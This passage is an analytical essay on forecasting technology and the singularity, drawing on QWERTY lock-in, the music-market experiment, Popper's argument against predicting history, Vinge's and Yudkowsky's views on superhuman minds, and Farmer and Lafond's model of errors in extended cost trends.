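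Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to train on the machines that employers owned. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while learning a new layout was hard for typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines started to offer QWERTY too. David thought the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

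Later research has discredited much of the evidence for that verdict. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no support for the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's design. Three ergonomic studies they cite put its speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, far below the 20–40% in the Apple advertisement that David had quoted. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study. In a 1956 US government experiment with 20 typists, those using his layout were less accurate, and the report advised against switching.

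Sholes had a good reason for the original QWERTY layout, which was to keep type bars from jamming. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, calculated how often two neighbouring bars on an 1896 Remington would strike in succession while someone typed out *A Tale of Two Cities*. The total was 158 with QWERTY, 5,099 with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 with an alphabetical one, so Sholes had solved his problem extremely well. Phones have no type bars, but they still use his layout. When a choice made for a good reason in 1873 persists through a century and a half of habit, that is still path dependence, even if nobody made a mistake.

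Whether another layout could have won matters more to a forecaster than whether QWERTY is inferior. If QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, as Liebowitz and Margolis conclude, then quality alone can't explain why it won, and someone trying to pick the winner in 1880 would have had little to go on. If the layouts are that similar, a different winner would also probably have changed typing speeds by at most a few per cent. Kurzweil expects this pattern, in which accidents settle the design but hardly affect performance.

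David himself said that one story can't establish how much of the world works this way. In a 2009 experiment, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to a bad product in laboratory markets and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This suggests that such lock-in may be rare, but laboratory markets lack the trained typists and schools that held QWERTY in place, so the result is weaker evidence about real markets than it seems.

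### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see whether another keyboard would have won, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to rerun a smaller competition, between songs, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

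The researchers randomly divided the people who could see download counts among eight separate "worlds". Each began with the same songs and no downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. If success depended only on the songs and the audience's general taste, all eight worlds should have produced much the same hits. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

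A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose without seeing any counts. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in all eight worlds than in that group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Watts wrote in The New York Times in 2007 that one song ranked 26th of 48 among the people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. A later run with 2,930 participants, who differed considerably from the first group in age, background and taste, gave similar results.

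Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because the eight worlds had the same songs and equivalent audiences. Quality did set limits, since the songs the independent group judged best rarely did badly and those it judged worst rarely did well. Salganik and colleagues also note that social influence makes success look predictable in hindsight, because people within one world come to agree with each other. Someone who had seen only the world where the 26th-best song came first could easily have found reasons why it deserved to. Historians of technology can observe only one world, so they should distrust explanations of why the winning technology was bound to succeed.

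The experiment is strong evidence that replayed histories can differ when people respond to each other's choices. It is weaker evidence about computing, because a buyer can measure how many calculations a chip does per dollar, while most people find it hard to say how good a song is. The researchers also compared each song's share of downloads rather than the total downloads in each world, and Kurzweil's analogy is about totals.

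### Inventions that come more than once

People often invent the same thing independently, which would seldom happen if the arrival of a technology depended on rare accidents. David calls Sholes "the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter". Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 in 1961, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and the others had more. The law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more teams arrive at almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

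This helps Kurzweil's argument. Suppose 20 teams are working on an invention, and each has an independent 20% chance of succeeding in a given year. The probability that they all fail that year is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so one team can go bankrupt or lose its best engineer without much effect on when the invention arrives.

But lists of multiple inventions can't include inventions that people could have made and didn't. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that Merton's numbers resemble the result of a simple game of chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples on a tree, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. About 368 apples will have no hand on them. Frequent duplication is therefore compatible with people missing more than a third of the inventions within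 reach. The match doesn't prove that invention works like this, since several other models could fit the same few numbers.

The evidence on timing is also mixed. In roughly a fifth of Merton's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed, and the science of genetics began only when other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. A forecaster in 1866 could have correctly predicted the science of genetics but, by relying on the date of Mendel's paper, expected it a generation too early.

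Multiple invention is therefore good evidence that a technology will come once the knowledge it needs is in place. It is much weaker evidence of when the technology will come, and almost no evidence of who will get there or what form it will take. People were bound to build mechanical clocks, for example, but the hands didn't have to go round the way they do now. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hand runs anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 are claims about dates, so multiple invention supports them only weakly.

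### A few firms and governments

*The Butterfly Effect of Technology* (Shababi, 2025) applies the butterfly effect to the date of the singularity. It lists developments that could bring that date forward, such as quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, and others that could delay it, such as regulation and a lack of investment. But the paper has no model or data, and it doesn't estimate how far any of these factors would move the date. Some of the changes it treats as small are also enormous, including a global recession and a major geopolitical conflict. Demonstrating a butterfly effect requires showing that a slight difference at the start leads to a large one later, as Lorenz did with his rounding error and the music experiment did with its parallel worlds.

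AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds fairly clear evidence of chaos in road traffic and more doubtful evidence in financial markets. It suggests that societies are probably chaotic in some respects but not others, and does not settle whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

In AI, one decision can matter without any butterfly effect, because so few organisations make the important decisions. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and a handful of laboratories train the strongest models. If three teams were capable of some advance, each with an independent 20% chance of making it in a given year, the chance that all of them would fail that year would be about 50%, compared with about 1% for twenty teams. Laboratories that rely on the same suppliers and answer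 to the same governments do not succeed or fail independently, so the real chance that they all fail is higher.

A recent American rule shows how much one government can affect the pace of AI development. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) reports that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Shababi's paper does not estimate the delay caused by any particular decision.

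Even so, the rule may change the world total very little. As long as buyers elsewhere want every chip factories can make, someone else will use the chips that Moonshot doesn't get. The rule would then affect who has the computing power, much as the urn's early draws affect the mix of colours but not the number of balls. It would reduce the total only if manufacturers made fewer chips because they had lost customers, or if the new users used the chips less effectively.

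A limit on all the leading laboratories at once would be different. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

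Such a wait would recur with new generations of models. If a generation would otherwise take six months and the full wait applied to each one, every generation would take between a third and a half longer, and ten generations would take about seven years instead of five. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people could keep working during the wait and not every new model would be much stronger than the last. But the delays would add up over time, so they would matter far more for a forecast about 2045 than for one about 2029.

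Kurzweil would presumably reply that his curve continued through wars and recessions. This is good evidence that progress in computing continues despite accidents, including very large ones. But the people who caused those wars and recessions weren't trying to slow computing down, and thousands of companies were free to carry on. His curve includes no case in which the leading governments agreed to hold the technology back, so we can't use it to estimate how much difference that would make.

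## Can anyone predict an invention, or a mind smarter than their own?

Accidents and governments can change when a technology arrives. The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection to forecasting history, that it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Vinge had a similar objection to describing life after the singularity, which would depend on the thoughts of a mind smarter than ours.

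### Popper's argument

Popper used "historicism" for the view that social scientists should predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. His main target was the Marxist belief that communism was inevitable. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought the arguments he had developed by 1935 showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted historicism on purely logical grounds.

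Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

Antibiotics and nuclear weapons make the first premise hard to deny. Popper considered the second the decisive step. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, a blog post that uses his argument against planning for the very distant future, notes that he gave the full proof in a later book and credited the technique to a conversation with Alan Turing in about 1950. He argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can predict its own future results. To forecast the answer it will reach tomorrow, it must do the work that produces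 the answer, and then it has the answer today. Adding more scientists doesn't help, because a society of them counts as one large predictor.

The proof covers only predictors that predict themselves. A teacher can predict what her pupils will know by summer because she already knows it, and an observer far ahead of us could in principle predict our science in the same way. This exception doesn't help Kurzweil, because he has no access to such an observer.

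The weaker step in Popper's argument is from its premises to its conclusion. Discoveries can strongly influence history even if some features of history don't depend on exactly what people discover. Popper partly accepted this, writing that his argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports a related criticism from Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development can't exist or can't be known. There might be a regularity in how fast scientists make discoveries, even if nobody can foresee what those discoveries will be. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) also held that the critique goes too far in places, and discussed to what extent claims about the long-run future can be falsifiable.

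### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In *After Virtue* (1981), he illustrated the second premise with a story. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. In describing the wheel, the forecaster has invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

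The story works only if the prediction is detailed. The forecaster could have said that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that now takes ten. That describes a need and leaves the solution open, yet anyone could check it after ten years. But some needs, such as a perpetual motion machine, may have no solution. A forecast of this kind therefore needs some evidence that the thing is possible, such as birds for flight or the human brain for machine intelligence.

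An idea is also different from a working machine. In 1945 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described relay satellites that would stay above one point on the equator, and the first one reached such an orbit in 1964. His description was detailed enough to count as inventing the concept, but it was still a good forecast of what engineers would build.

Vinge made his 1993 forecast without claiming to know the solution. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each had an independent 30% chance of working within thirty years, the chance that at least one would work is

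1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

But Vinge said the first three depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, there are effectively only two independent routes, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also specifies what a machine must do but not how it will work. He thought the method would come mainly from copying the brain. He was largely wrong about what would be discovered, as Popper would have expected, but he may still be right about the date.

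### Laws, trends and conditions

Popper accepted predictions that certain social developments will take place under certain conditions, and thought that economists, for example, could test their theories this way. An article from the Mises Institute gives the acceptable form as "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B, and the unacceptable form as "A will happen". Some of his followers are stricter. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* describes a disagreement with Brett Hall, who holds that all predictions involving people are prophecies. That can't be right, because a railway timetable is a prediction about people and is usually reliable enough to plan a day around.

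Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend depends on conditions and stops when they change. He thought historicists mistook their favourite trend for a law because they couldn't imagine what would end it. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* applies this distinction to AI, arguing that forecasts of comets and of the climate rest on physical laws, but forecasts of superintelligence rest only on trends. Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, disagrees and thinks the difference is one of degree. He points out that people can say what computing power equal to a brain's would cost in a given year if Moore's law continued, which is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed.

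Daniel's argument is stronger. As Lorenz pointed out, a forecast of the actual climate also needs a forecast of how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which can't be derived from the laws of physics. But climate forecasters still have a large advantage, because they can use physics to work out what follows from each level of emissions. There is no comparable theory for predicting how intelligent a machine will be with a given amount of computing.

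Kurzweil calls his trend a law, but he isn't quite the historicist Popper had in mind. He can imagine any single technology reaching its end, though he doesn't seem to imagine that the next one might come late. Popper could not object if Kurzweil said only that $1,000 will buy a certain amount of computing in a certain year provided the doubling continues. But to get an unconditional date such as 2045, Kurzweil has to drop that condition, and his forecast then depends on how reliably such trends continue.

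### The story nobody could write

Vinge first ran into his version of the problem as a young writer. He had published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, and wanted to write about the first human with the same enhancement. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection that Campbell told him he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else.

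Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. They would then drive progress, including the design of still smarter machines. A forecaster would have to be as clever as these machines to work out what they would think of.

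Vinge thought some developments before the singularity could be foreseen. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace faster. He also wrote a good deal about what would follow, including minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and the possible extinction of the human race. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects an email debate from five years later, in which he reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he enjoyed speculating about the aftermath even though he had no business doing so.

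The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying big changes would come when superhuman minds did. The complaint is fair from a forecaster's point of view, because no one can tell from "less understandable" which predictions are still safe to make.

Hal Finney, another participant, suggested that we might predict some of what superhuman minds would do, at a level we can grasp. People often say that we would understand such minds no better than insects understand us, but insects' simple models of the world predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. A butterfly correctly treats an approaching person as a possible threat, and ants, lice and cockroaches thrive around people. The comparison is less reassuring than Finney suggests, because a cockroach's instincts don't warn it about a new insecticide.

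### The winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of superhuman AI since the 1990s, was more exact about what remains predictable. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says he can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves but can confidently predict that the former world chess champion will beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't predict any of the turns a local friend will take on the way to the airport, but knows they will arrive there.

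*Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict its every move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. To build a better chess player than themselves, its programmers had to give up predicting its moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

Suppose you estimate, for each position, the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. Someone then builds RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for any given position is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered. Your probabilities don't reflect that Deep Blue chooses its moves because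 they lead to a win.

Even a system without intelligence can produce a predictable result through unpredictable actions. A reader's comment under *Belief in intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The same pattern holds for any system that keeps correcting its course towards a target and has enough power to reach it.

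To predict the result of a smarter agent's actions, a forecaster must know the agent's goal, have reason to think the agent can achieve it, and know roughly what the agent can do. Chess meets all three conditions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be restricted to the moves of a game, and we might not know its goal.

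A forecaster can correctly predict that Kasparov will win a chess game without knowing the final position. Similarly, predicting that a superintelligence will get what it wants leaves open a vast number of possible futures. *Vingean uncertainty* argues that some inferences are possible without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. A forecaster might therefore expect a superhuman civilisation to want a lot of energy, but couldn't infer from this whether it would keep any people around.

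### Describing what comes after a break

Kurzweil believes people can use their powers of abstraction to see past the singularity, and in his 2001 essay he made several predictions about what would follow. Most experience would take place in virtual reality. By the end of the century, nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. To people who stayed biological, the superhuman minds would look like "transcendent servants", meeting their needs with a trivial part of their power. The civilisation would still be human, because its machines would derive from human designs.

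A forecaster can call the singularity a rupture in history and still describe its aftermath without contradiction, just as someone who expects a revolution to sweep away all of a country's laws can predict that people will need to eat afterwards. But each prediction has to rest on something the rupture leaves in place, and not all of Kurzweil's do. His prediction about virtual reality depends on what people will want, which he misjudged badly for 2019, and his prediction about servants depends on what the machines will want. Vinge, who also extrapolated from the growth of hardware, called a similar picture of willing, godlike slaves a wonderful dream, but he thought extinction was possible too. We can't infer from the hardware trend which of these futures to expect.

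Kurzweil's figure for the power of future intelligence looks safer, but it assumes that his law will survive the change from human to machine inventors. The 1998 debate shows how much turns on such an assumption. Yudkowsky had sketched a case in which computers as capable as people take over the work of making faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster machines need one year for the next, then six months, and so on. The total is

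2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which computing power is infinite. Hanson objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of hardware. Even if total computing power were what mattered and came to dominate the economy, he thought, growth at the current rate would give a doubling time of perhaps two years. After four years, his economy would be four times as large and Yudkowsky's computers infinitely fast. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration of positive feedback and not as a realistic scenario. Both men could reason abstractly about the aftermath, but their answers depended on which regularity they assumed would continue.

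Kurzweil also argues that people will understand more as they merge with their technology. Michael Lorrey made a similar point in the debate, comparing the singularity to a horizon that recedes as the traveller advances. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it that way. He still kept the word "singularity" because the change might be as great as turning a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, into a human being, and it was unclear whether the person would still be the same person. Either way, better forecasts by enhanced people in the 2040s won't help anyone who has to plan in 2026.

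### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike comets, people react to forecasts about themselves. Popper named this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose family made a prophecy come true by trying to escape it. As a young man, Popper was drawn to such a forecast by the communists, who said that science had proved their victory inevitable, so anyone who resisted would only add to the bloodshed, and everyone had a duty to help. A forecast that attracts supporters in this way becomes more likely to come true, even if the reasoning behind it is poor.

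Moore's law is the most important example in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who regarded the law as "a set of industry expectations and goals".

The industry's roadmaps turned those expectations into a timetable. A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and testing equipment from many different firms, and it can't produce a new generation of chips until all of them are ready. A supplier that is ready three years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is three years late loses its customers, so everyone gains from agreeing on a date. The roadmaps listed what each part of the process would have to achieve in each future year and marked the requirements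 nobody yet knew how to meet, so that firms and researchers could concentrate on those. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Kurzweil doesn't accept this as the whole explanation because, as he correctly points out, computing per dollar was growing exponentially decades before anyone made a chip. But if the industry was partly aiming at the curve, its smoothness is weaker evidence that it will continue. The curve alone doesn't show how hard engineers are working to stay on it, just as a room held at 20°C by a thermostat doesn't show how close the heater is to full power as the winter gets colder.

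Warnings can have the opposite effect. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study based on computer simulations, concluded that if growth trends didn't change, the limits would become evident by 2072 and a sudden decline in population and industry would follow. It added that people could change the trends, and that the sooner they started, the better their chances. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* discusses this study alongside *The Population Bomb*, whose forecast of famines in the 1970s failed because it assumed exponential population growth with no technological or social progress. But the 1972 study made a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, since it stated its condition and urged readers to prevent it from being met. If there has been no collapse by 2072, telling whether the study was wrong or people listened to it will require checking whether the trends changed.

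Vinge doubted that warnings could stop the singularity. He argued that even if every government were in deadly fear of it, the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advances first. He was predicting how people would respond to his own prediction. The legislation that Amodei and others have proposed to slow AI down would test his argument if governments adopted it.

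A forecaster can sometimes allow for the response. Suppose that without any warning a disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and that announcing a probability p makes people careful enough to reduce the real chance to

0.5 × (1 − p)

If the forecaster announces 50%, the real chance falls to 25%, and she looks like an alarmist. If she announces one third, the real chance becomes 0.5 × 2/3, or one third, which matches her forecast. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon used the example of election forecasts to show that a forecast that stays correct after it is announced exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

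If people respond to a forecast all at once, there may be no number a forecaster can announce that turns out to be correct. Suppose governments act only when the announced risk is 30% or more, and acting reduces the real risk from 50% to 10%. Announcing 30% or more then makes the real risk 10%, and announcing less leaves it at 50%, so every announcement is wrong. The forecaster can still be correct by publishing both risks, 10% if governments act and 50% if they don't.

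## How fast does error grow when a technology trend is extended?

Popper warned that a trend can end when its conditions change, but his argument doesn't show how often this happens or how large the resulting forecast errors are. Past data can help estimate both. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple method of extending trends, using data from dozens of technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In this kind of test, called a hindcast, they picked a past year, forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

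### Shocks that accumulate

Forecasters often fit a straight line through the logarithms of all past costs and treat each year's distance from it as a passing disturbance. Farmer and Lafond instead treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock n(t) is random, with a standard deviation of K. Each year starts where the last one ended, so shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher.

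To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and add τ times the estimated drift. They estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. When these changes are added up, all the values in between cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs:

estimated μ = (y(t) − y(t − m))/m

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks push the cost off course, and after τ independent shocks the squared error averages τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes. Its squared error averages K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

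K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond then divide each error by the technology's noise, so that they can compare steady technologies with erratic ones. But they have to estimate the noise too, from the same m changes, and this adds a further factor:

average squared error, in units of the estimated K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The extra factor is 2 when m is 5, but only 1.06 when m is 37.

The terms τ and τ²/m are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. At shorter horizons, future shocks contribute more to the error, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At longer horizons, the error in the slope contributes more, and the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

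### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies and set m to 5, so that even short series would yield many forecasts. Starting from every possible year, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

They attribute the difference to correlated shocks, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock recur the following year. With θ = 0.63, a shock that cuts costs by 10% this year cuts them by roughly another 6% next year. The formula for the squared error, again leaving out the factor for estimated noise, becomes

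[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²)

For long series and horizons, this comes to about 1.9 times the uncorrected value.

The corrected model matches the errors at nearly all horizons, but Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to produce that match. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, which fits the errors poorly. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in slope. They acknowledge that the series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. Still, they fitted only one number to thousands of forecasts, and the pattern of error growth with the horizon was there before they adjusted it.

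Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes tested in detail, so old data on a trend were still useful. There was also some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. This bias was slight and the long-range data were limited, but Kurzweil's computing forecasts have also overestimated progress.

### Twenty years of transistors

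The transistor is a good worked example because its price has fallen quickly and fairly steadily. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of the price drifts by −0.50 a year, a price fall of about 39% annually, with noise of 0.24. They have 38 years of data, so m is 37. Over twenty years, the central forecast is that the logarithm falls by 20 × 0.50 = 10, which means the price falls by a factor of about 22,000.

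Without the correction for correlated shocks, the squared error in units of K² is

20 + 20²/37 = 30.8

Its square root is 5.55, and multiplying that by the noise of 0.24 gives 1.33. Multiplying again by 2.03 gives 2.70 for a 95% band. The 2.03 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the noise being an estimate. Since e^2.70 is about 15, the actual price should be within a factor of 15 of the forecast. At 0.50 a year, the trend covers 2.70 in 5.4 years, so a forecast of when the price will reach a given level could be off by about that long.

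With θ = 0.63, the squared error rises to 57.0. The same steps give 7.55 × 0.24 × 2.03 = 3.67, which is a factor of about 40, or 7 years. With only five past changes and no correction, the squared error is 20 + 20²/5 = 100, of which 80 comes from the slope. The multiplier also rises to 2.78 because five changes give a poor estimate of the noise.

| History and method | Squared error, in units of K² | 95% band, as a factor of price | 95% band, in years |
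|---|---|---|---|
| 37 changes, independent shocks | 30.8 | 15 either way | 5 |
| 37 changes, correlated shocks | 57.0 | 40 either way | 7 |
| 5 changes, independent shocks | 100 | 780 either way | 13 |

The bands in years are approximate because dividing by 0.50 assumes that the price covers the remaining distance at the expected rate. If the price is late because the true slope is shallower, it will take longer. Delays can therefore be larger than the table shows, while early arrivals are usually closer to the forecast.

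Errors in an extended technology trend grow much more slowly than errors in a chaotic system, where a small error in the present state multiplies by the same factor in every period. Doubling the horizon at most roughly doubles the typical error in the logarithm of cost. For transistors, the corrected error band is about 5 years either way at a horizon of 10 years, 7 years at 20 and 12 years at 40. The 40-year band is a factor of about 430 in price either way, but transistor prices fall fast enough to change by that factor in 12 years.

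Reducing the error also takes different data. A weather forecaster needs more precise measurements of today's atmosphere, whereas someone extending a cost trend already knows today's price well enough and needs a longer price history. A weather forecaster who can no longer predict individual storms can still use the average weather for July. A cost that follows a random walk has no usual range to return to, so the forecast error keeps growing.

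### Faster technologies are noisier

A fast trend protects Kurzweil's dates well against mistakes about the target, but less well against shocks, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Writing |μ| for the yearly rate of improvement, their fitted line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76|μ|

An error in years is the error in the logarithm divided by |μ|, so it depends on

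K/|μ| = 0.76 + 0.02/|μ|

This is 1.16 for a technology that improves at 0.05 a year and 0.80 for one that improves at 0.50. The second technology improves ten times as fast, but the error in its predicted date is only about 30% smaller. If noise didn't rise with speed, the error would be a tenth as large. With a curved fit, the faster technology's error is nearly 50% smaller. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern, but they suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations or that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns.

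Transistors therefore make extrapolation look more reliable than it usually is. Their ratio is 0.48, while a typical technology improving at the same rate would have a ratio of 0.80 and a corrected 20-year band of 12 years either way, compared with 7 for transistors. Solar panel prices have fallen much less steadily, with a drift of −0.10, noise of 0.15 and a ratio of 1.5. Farmer and Lafond expected them to keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, but still gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

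### What the hindcasts leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement on each complete series, and a forecaster partway through one wouldn't have had the later data. Their 6,391 forecasts therefore leave out serious mistakes such as expecting nuclear power to get cheaper.

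Farmer and Lafond also chose the original 66 technologies based on what data were available. People tend to record prices for decades only if a product stays on sale, so failures such as supersonic airliners are probably under-represented. Errors for a technology picked early in its life are therefore likely to be larger than the formula implies.

There is also much less evidence for longer forecasts. Judging by the lengths of their series, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for a 20-year hindcast, and only two of those, transistors and memory chips, concern computing. In the study's own check, including horizons of up to 73 years made little difference to the results. However, every hindcast beyond 34 years uses a single series, the cost of American milk, so the method has not been directly tested on computing at the 40-year horizon of Kurzweil's 2045 forecast.

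The formula also covers only what hardware will cost, not what machines built from it will be able to do.

### Does a better law help?

Moore's law uses only the date to predict cost. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost depends on experience instead, falling by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost ∝ (total production)^(−w)

If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes cost ∝ e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −wg. Most of the technologies in these studies had roughly exponential production for long periods, so the two laws are hard to distinguish using past data. Their predictions would differ if production stopped growing, since only Wright's law implies that progress would then slow.

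Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013 on nearly the same data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's not far behind. Nagy's team also found that the square root of the error in the logarithm grew by about 0.025 a year, so the error grows with the square of the horizon, faster than in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Nagy's team had treated deviations from the trend line as temporary, and Farmer and Lafond report that this made short-term forecasts less accurate.

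Later work also applied the random-walk method to Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which takes into account how much has been produced, was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar one in the same direction, which suggests that both miss the same shocks.

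In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues tested forecasts of this general type against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Nearly all had improved faster than forecast, probably because government policies and changing markets had transformed the energy sector. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction at long horizons, so adding a standard delay to every extended trend would be a mistake.

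### AI trends with two years of history

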